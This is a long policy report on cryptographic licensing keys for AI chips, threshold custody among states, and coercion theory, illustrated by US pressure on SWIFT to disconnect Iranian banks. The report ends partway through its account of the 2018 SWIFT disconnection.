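# Weaponized interdependence and AI chip licensing keys: what the pressure on SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan suggests about key holders

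## AI chip licensing keys and the states that might hold them

AI chip licensing is a proposal to govern artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train and run the largest AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Under a licensing scheme, each chip would work only while it held a current licence, a short file cryptographically signed by some authority. The authority would sign licences with a secret number called the licensing key, and whoever controlled that key would decide which chips could run.

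People who work on AI policy are interested in chips because very few firms make them and because chips, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied over the internet. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and trace their supply to a handful of companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States.

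Holding the key to every advanced chip would give one government a great deal of power, so some proposals would divide the power to sign licenses among several states. This would limit the strongest state's control only if it could not force the others to sign or refuse. No states share custody of chip keys as of December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from US pressure on foreign firms and their governments, in the cases of the bank messaging network SWIFT and the Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines.

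### How a chip checks its licence

The usual design is offline licensing, in which the chip needs no connection to the licensor. The licence is a file that the owner can obtain by any means, including email. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It builds on two earlier reports, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp.

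Suppose an operator runs one chip on monthly licences. The chip's clock ticks two billion times a second, so thirty days of continuous use come to about 5.2 × 10^15 ticks. (Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15, which would keep this chip going for a little under six days.) On 1 April the operator loads the licence for April, and the chip makes four checks before accepting it:

- the device number in the licence is the chip's own;
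- the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, so that nobody can use one licence twice;
- the allowance is a sensible figure and not, say, a negative one;
- the signature matches the licensor's public key, which sits in the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down through April and reaches zero at the end of the month, when the chip halts and checks for another licence. If the operator has already loaded the one for May, work continues. Otherwise the chip returns an error and computes nothing until a valid licence arrives. In this minimal version, an operator who switches the chip off on 10 April loses the remaining twenty days.

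Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a chip's performance to 1% of normal. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that uses licences to unlock features already present in a processor.

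In either case, the licensor can disable the chip by ceasing to sign licences, without sending a command to switch it off. How soon the chip stops working depends on how many licences the owner has stored. Petrie wants chips to hold several licences at once, so that a late one does not interrupt legitimate work, but he also lists stockpiling among the attacks on the system and suggests that licensors demand proof of use before they issue more. A reserve that lets a smuggler keep running chips for three months would also give a law-abiding state three months to negotiate if somebody had pressed the licensor to cut it off.

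Very short licences could also use up the one-way fuses on the chip, which are the most secure place to record used licences. Petrie guesses that perhaps tens or hundreds of these fuses are free. At one fuse per licence, monthly licensing would use sixty in five years.

### Signatures and thresholds

A digital signature depends on two very large numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The private key, which its holder keeps secret, turns a message into a signature. Anyone may have the public key, which shows whether a signature came from that private key and whether the message was altered after it was signed. Working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long, so the chip can carry the public key openly. If an operator added a zero to April's allowance, the signature would no longer match.

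The check doesn't depend on why an official signed, so a signature made under threat is still valid and the chip will run.

If a single private key licenses every chip, anyone who copies the key can license any chip, and so can a government that controls the person who keeps it. A t-of-n threshold scheme spreads that risk among n key holders by requiring at least t of them to take part in each signature. If the threshold is three of five, no holder can license a chip alone, and the others can still do so if one is absent. A minority holder is any holder, other than the dominant power, that cannot authorise a licence without other holders.

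Engineers can build a threshold by having the chip store five public keys and count the valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a routine of this kind, which checks each signature against that signer's own key. Alternatively, each holder can keep a fragment of one private key, and any three holders can use their fragments to produce one ordinary signature without anybody assembling the whole key. A signature made from fragments usually doesn't record who signed, as separate signatures do, so a government that had given in to pressure could hide it more easily.

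Even with separate signatures, suspicion is hard to dispel. *Technical Options* points out that showing the signature proves that a holder signed an update, but proving that a holder has not signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

### Permission for one chip and rules for all of them

The key described so far is used to license a particular chip to run for a limited time. If a state signs such a licence against its will, the effect ends when the licence expires. A key may also control firmware updates that change the rules on all chips. An update might change which uses need a licence or whose signature counts.

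Rule changes are more dangerous to sign under pressure, because they can make themselves hard to reverse. *Technical Options* would let different kinds of update require different numbers of signatures, and it notes that an update could change how the chip accepts later updates. If key holders were coerced into signing such an update even once, it could permanently remove the reluctant ones from the scheme.

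Petrie's firmware design has a related weakness. The licensor's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Even if five states shared the licensing key securely, the manufacturer could put a different public key in its next release, and the states' key would not work on chips running it. Petrie worries about somebody stealing the manufacturer's signing key or getting an employee to misuse it, but a government with legal authority over the manufacturer might be able to order it to sign the new firmware.

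Ansari describes another design by Petrie, in which the factory fixes the public keys in read-only memory when it makes the chip. Later updates therefore cannot remove a key holder, but nobody can replace one that has fallen under another state's control.

The distinction between licences and rules is less clear for the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a tool for agreements between states. A flexHEG seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything passing in and out and can enforce rules on it. This processor could keep chips up to date by blocking any chip whose owner had not installed a firmware update in, say, the past three months. Key holders who refused to sign any updates would then stop every chip in the scheme without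 refusing any licences.

### Who might hold the keys

The simplest licensor is one government. Petrie leaves the choice of licensor open, but he meant his design to support American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. A single regulator could decide quickly and would need no treaty, but every other country's data centres would then run at that regulator's discretion.

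The chipmaker could also hold the keys, and it already has the servers and customer records. Petrie thinks it is probably the wrong choice because a company might grant licences to avoid the bad publicity of denying them, though he would let it distribute licences that a regulator had approved. A foreign buyer has another reason to doubt this choice, because the chipmaker must obey the laws of the country where it is incorporated.

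Petrie suggests that a group of states could hold the keys jointly as a precaution against theft. Each licence could require signatures from every regulator in the group, or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds. By 2025 the idea had become openly political. Under the flexHEG proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules, and a large new training run could require several states' approval. Ansari finds similar suggestions elsewhere in the literature and compares them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

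None of this has been built. Ansari rates multiparty approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and finds no prototype. The open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. The last question matters because a state under pressure may fail to respond if it is afraid to refuse openly.

The appeal to smaller states is still easy to see, because most of them buy their advanced chips from abroad and a sole licensor could shut those chips down after the sale. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one, is that many states will not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage over their computing. A similar concern applies to who builds the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025)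 consider having rival blocs build the protective enclosures for each other's chips. They think this would probably not work for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc could plant flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips.

A share in the key would let a small state see what the group was signing and withhold its own signature, though this would not usually amount to a veto. The main value of a share is protection against a single hostile government. Under a three-of-five rule, the small state's chips would stop working only if three governments withheld their signatures. This protection depends on the other holders being free to decide for themselves.

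### What exists in December 2026

Current American law and products deal with where chips are and who may buy them, but do not require authorization for a chip to run.

The word "licence" can mislead here, because an export licence is legal permission to ship or transfer a chip, and the chip itself does not check for it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added several new export licence requirements for advanced chips, including for shipments or transfers to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises these requirements.

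The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would add a way to check where exported chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would require $12 million in spending through 2031. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic visits by auditors. An earlier draft partly ruled out an off-switch. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed performance throttling until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a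 Washington think tank.

Congress has not yet decided whether to pass the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating its language for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described the measures as still under consideration and quoted one advocate of AI safety legislation who put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65%.

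Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which reports which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. A licensor could use this kind of information to decide whether to renew a licence, but Fleet Intelligence has no licensing mechanism.

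Operating licences have one declared sponsor in Congress. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that he would put forward a stricter proposal in 2027. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that advanced processors would need a licence to operate and that each would have to verify it before connecting. Before the Chip Security Act appeared, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up, but the Act took up only the tracking. His party will control the House from January, which improves his chances of a hearing. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he would share licensing power with other governments.

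### Chokepoints, coercion and persuasion

A chokepoint is a point in a network or supply chain that others must pass through and cannot quickly replace. The firm or state that runs it is the chokepoint holder. SWIFT is one example, because banks around the world rely on its messages to arrange payments. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, is another. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of chokepoints to gather information or cut others off. Chip licensing would deliberately create a new chokepoint, because every chip would depend on the key holders again each month.

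In this report, coercion means that a holder signs, or withholds its signature, because another state has threatened it with some loss. In forced approval, the holder signs something it would otherwise have refused to sign. In forced refusal, it withholds a signature it would otherwise have given. The threat need not be public, and the threatening state need not carry it out, so successful coercion often leaves no penalty in the historical record.

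A key holder is persuaded when it complies because it has come to believe that the request is right or serves its own interests. If evidence convinces four governments that a data centre is being used to build weapons, and all four decline to renew its licences, shared custody has worked as intended, even if the dominant power supplied the evidence. The outcome alone does not show whether a government was persuaded or coerced, and governments have reasons to obscure this. Ministers may cite shared security concerns after yielding to a threat, or blame foreign pressure for a decision they agreed with.

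Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state imposes on foreigners for dealing with a party it has sanctioned, even where the foreigners' own law allows it. Ordinary, or primary, sanctions bind a country's own citizens and companies and the business they do on its territory. With secondary sanctions, the United States can tell a European bank that it will lose its accounts at American banks, and so its ready access to dollars, if it keeps handling payments for a sanctioned Iranian bank, even if those payments are legal in Europe.

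## Questions that show whether a chokepoint holder can be coerced

The theory of weaponized interdependence tries to explain which states can turn a network against others. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that ordinary commerce tends to draw traffic into a few central places, which a few governments control. They were responding to a common view of globalisation, which held that trade and finance spread power among so many firms and countries that no one state could exploit them.

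### How a hub becomes a weapon

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Among the reasons Farrell and Newman give is that newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties, which produces a large gap after thousands of newcomers have joined. Many services also become more useful to each user as others join. For example, a bank gains little from a messaging system that its partners don't use. Roughly 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977, and some 11,000 did by 2016.

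Leaving a hub is harder than joining one. A rival service has to be better and also persuade many users to move at about the same time, because nobody wants to be first on an empty network. Hubs can therefore last for years after their users come to dislike them. Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States.

A government that controls a hub can gain two powers. The first is the ability to see what passes through the hub, called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The second is the ability to shut others out of the hub, called the chokepoint effect. In an ordinary embargo, a state closes its own market and the target can look for other partners, but a target shut out of a hub loses its easy connection to everyone else who uses it.

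Farrell and Newman set two conditions for using these powers. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and it must have domestic institutions that can exploit it, such as a law that lets officials give the hub orders and an agency equipped to do so. The European Union met only the first condition for SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels. It had no equivalent of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs American sanctions, and it controlled SWIFT only when its member states, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on formal sanctions.

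Farrell and Newman chose their two case studies, SWIFT and the internet, for their different conditions. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together had the jurisdiction and institutions to extract information and to cut banks off, so the theory predicts that they could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States had jurisdiction by itself because so much traffic runs through American companies and data centres. Its laws let it demand data from those companies but gave it few ways to make them exclude anyone. The theory therefore predicts that the United States could use the internet for surveillance, with or without its allies' consent, but not as a chokepoint.

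Events matched both predictions. The United States had the same army and consumer market in both cases, so its size alone cannot explain the difference. But the internet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because American officials also believed that an open internet served their country's interests. They may have held back because they didn't want a chokepoint, regardless of what their institutions allowed. Farrell and Newman acknowledge both motives and fairly describe the two cases as a "plausibility probe".

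### Pressing a hub that lies abroad

People use "weaponized interdependence" for two situations that differ for the holder. In one, a state uses a hub within its own legal jurisdiction. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT. The subpoenas were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and the Treasury did not have to persuade the Belgian government first.

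In the other, the hub lies under foreign law, and the state has to get the hub's operator or home government to cooperate, usually by threatening to close a different hub that it controls, such as the American banking system. Farrell and Newman's two conditions show whether a state can make such a threat, but not whether the foreign holder will give in. Farrell and Newman doubt that the United States could easily have forced SWIFT to cut off Iran in 2012 if Europe had been united against it.

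Chip keys held by other states would fall into this second situation. American officials might be able to order an American key holder to sign, but they would have to persuade the Dutch government to sign or penalize it for refusing. Political scientists have older theories about when that works.

### When a threat works

*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which takes a thing regardless of what its owner wants, from coercion, which makes the owner hand it over. Someone who steals a copy of a signing key has used brute force, whereas a government that threatens a key holder still needs the holder to make a choice.

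For the threat to work, the target has to believe it, and the threatened harm has to exceed the cost of complying. The target also has to believe that it will escape the harm if it complies. These conditions fit into a simple inequality. Let *H* be the harm threatened, *C* the cost of complying, *p* the chance of punishment after a refusal, and *q* the chance of the same punishment after compliance. Refusing costs *pH* on average and complying costs *C* + *qH*, so a target that weighs only these costs will comply when

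*C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

Suppose a country faces a threat to $10 billion of its trade. If it thinks there is a 60% chance of punishment if it refuses and no chance if it complies, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $6 billion. If it comes to think there is a 50% chance of punishment even after complying, it should refuse any demand that costs it more than $1 billion.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that scholars and officials have neglected this last risk. American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger states in general have succeeded in only 36% of attempts to change a target's behaviour. Pauly attributes these low rates to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable also make its promise to stop less believable. Targets have more reason to doubt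 the promise when the coercer has other demands outstanding, or when a second state could punish them anyway. They may also fear that conceding will reveal something that invites new threats.

The coercer and the target were not allies in any of Pauly's four main cases, the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. A friendly government has less reason to fear being punished even if it complies, but it might still expect one concession to lead to another request.

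### Why allies concede more than rivals

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that sanctions work better against allies than against enemies, even though states are readier to hurt enemies. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender worries that giving way now will weaken it in the next one, so it holds out even when the sanctions do it great harm. An ally expects fewer disputes and pays more attention to its immediate losses. But senders are reluctant to threaten an ally unless a standoff would hurt the ally much more than it would hurt them. The table sets out Drezner's predictions.

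| Cost of a standoff | Between allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher for the target than for the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Only slightly higher for the target | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner opens the book with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it held all of Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, and lost the 1992 election partly as a result. His successor's government agreed to freeze new settlements.

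Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, also tested the argument statistically and reported strong support for it. The sanctions that the Trump administration reimposed on Iran from 2018 fit the argument too. Drezner's *How not to sanction* reports that they did crippling damage but won no observable concessions.

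Control of a hub makes it easier to threaten allies. In his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner expected states that control hubs to attempt coercion more often, though not necessarily to succeed. He observed that American secondary sanctions had worked against European allies, while the financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had failed to coerce either government.

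But allies don't always give way. Washington threatened to stop sharing intelligence with allies that let the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE into their 5G mobile networks, and the results were mixed. Drezner attributes this largely to how much Huawei equipment those networks already contained. Removing it would have been expensive, so *C*, as defined above, was high.

### The six questions

Network theory and coercion theory together suggest six things to find out about any chokepoint holder under pressure:

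1. What legal reach does the coercer have over the holder, or over something the holder needs?
2. What would the holder lose by complying, and what would it lose by refusing?
3. Does the holder's home government agree with the coercer's aim?
4. Can the coercer see whether the holder has complied?
5. What substitutes exist, both for the chokepoint and for whatever the coercer threatens to withhold?
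6. Who could retaliate, and against whom?

A coercing state has the most legal reach over a firm with staff, records or a factory on its territory, because it can give the firm a direct order with little need to bargain. If the firm has none of these but needs dollars or American parts, the state can only threaten to withhold them, and it needs an agency with the authority to carry out the threat.

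The losses that matter are the ones the holder expects, including those from any further demands it foresees. A firm and its home government may weigh these losses differently, since the firm may think mainly about losing a customer while the government thinks about its relations with two great powers.

If the home government shares the coercer's aim, it loses little by complying, and even a mild threat may be enough. Its public position may not reflect what it wants. Farrell and Newman report that, after initial protests in Europe over American access to SWIFT data, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the access as long as the United States shared what it found.

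A coercer can make punishment depend on compliance only if it can observe compliance. The panopticon effect supports the chokepoint effect in one way here, because a state that can read a hub's traffic can check whether the hub has shut somebody out. A government that concedes in public also shows other states that it will yield to pressure, so secrecy makes conceding easier.

Substitutes can weaken the coercer in two ways. Forcing a holder to cut somebody off achieves little if the victim can go elsewhere, as buyers usually can in the world oil market, where Farrell and Newman find no single point of control. The coercer's threat also loses force if the holder can replace what it stands to lose, though a substitute that takes five years to build doesn't help a holder that has to answer this month. When China withheld exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, during a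 dispute with Japan in 2010, it seems to have got its way, but Drezner writes that the long-term effect was to weaken China's ability to coerce.

The holder or its allies can retaliate, and that prospect makes the coercer's threat less believable. The state that the coercer wants to cut off can also retaliate, so the holder has to weigh punishment by one power if it refuses against punishment by the other if it complies. When Western governments threatened to use SWIFT against Russia after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev warned that Russia's reaction would be "without limits".

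The answers cannot be added up into a score, because most of the other questions don't matter if the coercer has complete legal control, and a holder that agrees with the demand may comply even when the coercer has almost no leverage.

### How the evidence misleads

Past cases are not a fair sample, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will usually concede before they begin. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that most successful coercion should therefore involve sanctions that a state threatened but never imposed. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, similarly criticizes earlier research for looking only at sanctions that states had imposed. He built a statistical model that treats the decision to impose sanctions and their success as linked.

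The error could be large. Suppose a state makes 100 threats in private. Forty targets give in at once. Another 30 refuse, and the state quietly drops the matter. The last 30 refuse and face sanctions, and six of them eventually concede. A historian who can find only the sanctions will calculate a success rate of 20% (six in 30), when the true rate is 46%.

Famous case studies can mislead in the other direction. The pressure on SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan is well known partly because public decisions followed it. If another government refused a similar demand and heard no more, only a few ministries may have a record of it. In the invented example, a historian who knew only of the forty quiet concessions would conclude that the state always got its way.

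Some threats leave no record because nobody states them. Schelling notes that in 1847 American forces did not need to spell out what they could do to Mexico City, because they had already shelled Vera Cruz. A finance minister who has watched other countries' banks pay American fines can likewise work out what refusal might bring. Potential targets may also protect themselves in advance. Drezner finds that many attempts to weaponize a network failed because the targets had seen them coming. Morgan and Kobayashi emphasise in *Talking to the Hand* that each side in a sanctions dispute acts partly on what it expects the other to do. Looking only at what each side did can therefore hide its reasons.

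Historians can also mistake agreement for coercion. When the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012, it was responding both to American pressure and to its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme. Timing can help separate the two, since a government that was preparing the measure before anyone pressed for it probably wanted it. If the government keeps the measure after the pressure ends, that is also some evidence that it wanted it.

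The strongest evidence of coercion comes from cases where the holder complied even though it or its government openly opposed the aim. In 2018, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, while the EU resisted. Even then, SWIFT publicly gave a different reason, the stability of the financial system.

### Objections to the theory

Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, reviews chapters by contributors to the 2021 volume who doubted how much weaponized interdependence achieves. Bruce Jentleson objects that Farrell and Newman measure a state's power but give too little attention to whether using it brings the intended result. Mikhail Krutikhin describes how Russia tried to exploit its position as Europe's gas supplier, and European countries responded by diversifying their supplies. Thomas Oatley considers why financial sanctions worked on terrorist groups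 and brought Iran to negotiate but did less against Russia. These examples mostly concern the final target of the pressure. The firm or ally in the middle can give in even when the final target does not, as European companies did over Iran.

Another chapter suggests the theory is too narrow. Florian David Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied the American decision to expel Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, a network without one dominant hub. They found that key members of such a network can still coerce others, but at a higher price. Replacing Turkish suppliers would probably cost more than $1.5 billion.

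The historian Harold James argues that if a state uses its chokepoints too often, others will build alternatives and the chokepoints will lose their value. "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse," he writes. Farrell and Newman share the concern and think American allies pose the greater risk, because West European states either already control important hubs or could credibly build their own. They also report that the initial American decision to cut ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have made the Chinese government rethink its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

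Stuster doubts that overuse is the cause. He argues that a rising power such as China would probably build its own networks whatever the United States did, and that the mere possibility of a cut-off should be enough to make others prepare. The alternatives had also achieved little when he wrote. Europe set up a payment channel to keep trading with Iran after 2018, but many European companies left Iran anyway and no other country's trade went through the channel. The evidence up to 2021 therefore fits a slow decline in American leverage better than a sudden one, and a slow decline would not help a holder under pressure at the time.

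Overuse of chokepoints may matter more before a network exists. Drezner suggests that many hubs grew because their members did not foresee how a government could use them. Private firms and cooperatives built these hubs, and small states found them less alarming than anything run by a great power. Shared custody of chip keys would lack that advantage, since governments would be building the hub openly. A cautious state would examine who could pressure the key holders before buying chips that depended on them.

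## How the United States got SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks but does not handle the money. If an Italian refinery buys oil from Iran in euros, its bank sends the seller's bank a SWIFT message giving the amount and the accounts to use. The two banks, or a third bank where both have accounts, then adjust their balances. If SWIFT disconnects the Iranian bank, payment is still possible, but the banks have to exchange instructions by slower and less secure means, such as telex, which SWIFT's founders wanted to replace.

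SWIFT has disconnected groups of Iranian banks twice, in March 2012 and November 2018. The United States wanted both cut-offs. The European Union, whose law SWIFT must obey, ordered the first and opposed the second. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much a home government's opposition protects a company from US pressure.

### SWIFT's owners and overseers

European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they did not want to rely on the messaging system that a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York (now Citibank), was developing. Farrell and Newman report that the founders chose a site near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 SWIFT was carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

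SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. About 2,400 shareholders, all financial institutions, elect its 25 directors. The G10 central banks and the European Central Bank oversee it, with the National Bank of Belgium as lead overseer. They mainly check that the system is secure and reliable. SWIFT maintains that decisions about sanctions belong solely to governments and legislators.

The Federal Reserve is one of twelve overseers of SWIFT, a Belgian company, and this role gives Washington no power to order a disconnection. The United States could still put pressure on SWIFT because the company kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which exposed it to American subpoenas, and because its directors worked for banks that did business in dollars.

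PYMNTS's *UANI Calls on SWIFT's Board of Directors to Take Action* names 24 people who sat on the board with the chairman in early 2012. Only one, from J.P. Morgan, worked for an American bank. But others came from Deutsche Bank, HSBC, UBS and BNP Paribas, which needed the American banking system to make dollar payments for their customers. These banks had good reason to fear the US Treasury. In 2014 BNP Paribas paid nearly $1 billion in one settlement over alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran and Sudan, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026).

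### American access to SWIFT's records

Governments sought data from SWIFT long before they asked it to disconnect anyone. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks for the information. It resisted such requests for much of the 1990s.

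SWIFT complied with the US Treasury's subpoenas after September 2001 and supplied the data secretly until the *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. European politicians then objected on privacy grounds. According to Farrell and Newman, the American government sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to defend the programme. It survived, and an agreement between the United States and the EU now covers the transfers.

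SWIFT had turned down a request that carried no penalty, but it complied with a legal order that it could not easily escape. Threatening SWIFT also carried a risk for the Treasury, whose officials raised the concern in 2012 that the company might become less helpful with its data.

### 2012: a Senate bill and a European order

The campaign to remove Iran from SWIFT began outside government. United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), a group that prominent American policymakers started in the 2000s, accused SWIFT of helping the Iranian economy. By SWIFT's count, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used the network in 2010.

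On 30 January 2012 UANI wrote to SWIFT's chairman, Yawar Shah. It argued that Iran was using the network to finance a nuclear weapons programme and terrorism, and that SWIFT was breaking American and European sanctions law and its own bylaws. UANI also wrote to each of the other directors, urging them to act and warning that SWIFT's reputation was at risk.

The US Senate Banking Committee responded within days, adopting language on 2 February that would let the government sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. SWIFT at first defended its work with Iran. It then promised, in a statement quoted by PYMNTS, to "find the right multilateral legal framework" for addressing the issue, in effect asking governments for an order it could obey.

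The Obama administration had tried to prevent the Senate's threat. The best account of its resistance is *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favoured the sanctions. It reports that the Treasury warned senators in January 2012 that SWIFT might cooperate less against terrorist finance and that other countries might build a rival network. The senators went ahead anyway. By the middle of February the administration was pressing the EU to close SWIFT to Iran, and on 29 February Clinton publicly called the cutoff a very effective way to isolate the country.

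The Council of the EU, in which the member governments vote, then banned companies such as SWIFT from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. SWIFT announced the decision on 15 March and disconnected the banks at 16:00 GMT on 17 March. The *New York Times* reported that as many as 30 banks were cut off.

SWIFT cut off the Iranian banks in March 2012, five months before President Obama signed the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, which authorised sanctions on SWIFT. In February and March, the threat was a bill that had passed one committee. Accounts of the episode often get this sequence wrong, and FDD credits the disconnection to the legislation. Nobody ever sanctioned SWIFT under the Act, so the case would not appear in a list of sanctions that states have imposed.

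SWIFT had little choice once the EU had acted, because a Belgian company has to obey EU law. The United States put pressure mainly on European governments, some of which were already worried about Iran's nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without the United States. The 2012 cutoff is therefore a case of a powerful state winning over a company's home government through some mixture of threat and agreement, though the public record does not show how much each mattered.

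### 2018: an American deadline and European opposition

Iran made its return to SWIFT a priority in the nuclear negotiations, which ended in an agreement in July 2015. The EU took many Iranian banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them over the following weeks. On 18 February, MEED's *Iranian banks reconnect to Swift* (2016) reported that Iran's central bank had declared reconnection complete for every Iranian bank no longer under sanctions, including itself. Some banks stayed off the network. MEED's *Iranian banks to return to Swift* names Ansar Bank, Bank Saderat and Mehr Bank among those that remained under sanctions for alleged links to activities such as the ballistic missile programme.

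President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. The Treasury then warned that it would sanction financial messaging services that did not disconnect Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November. This time the threat had a legal basis in Section 220 of the August 2012 act, which allows the president to sanction companies that provide such services to listed Iranian banks.

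American banks depend on SWIFT too, so if the Treasury had barred Americans from dealing with it, the ban would have disrupted the United States' own financial system. In a memo published on 10 October, FDD argued that Section 220 was broad enough for the Treasury to sanction SWIFT's officials or the banks represented on its board without sanctioning SWIFT itself.

Sanctions on banks such as Deutsche Bank or HSBC would have kept SWIFT's messages moving, but they would have caused serious disruption of their own. A threat to penalize a few executives would have been more credible, because carrying it out would have hurt the United States less.

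FDD's memo is evidence of what the law allowed and what supporters of the sanctions wanted, but not of threats by officials against any particular director. The clearest public threat came from Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who said the United States might sanction SWIFT if it worked with the roughly 50 Iranian banks on the American list, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Disconnects From Iran’s Banks*.

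European governments wanted to save the nuclear agreement and resented the American demands. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The EU used its Blocking Statute to forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions, so SWIFT risked a European penalty if it cut off the Iranian banks and an American one if it didn't.

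But European leaders disagreed about how far to go. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, wanted Europe to have its own payment channels. According to FDD, Chancellor Angela Merkel was unenthusiastic about an alternative to SWIFT because she valued what the existing system contributed to security.

SWIFT announced the suspension on Monday 5 November, the day the American sanctions came back into force. That Friday its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, said SWIFT would disconnect some Iranian banks over the weekend, as Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability, integrity’* reports.

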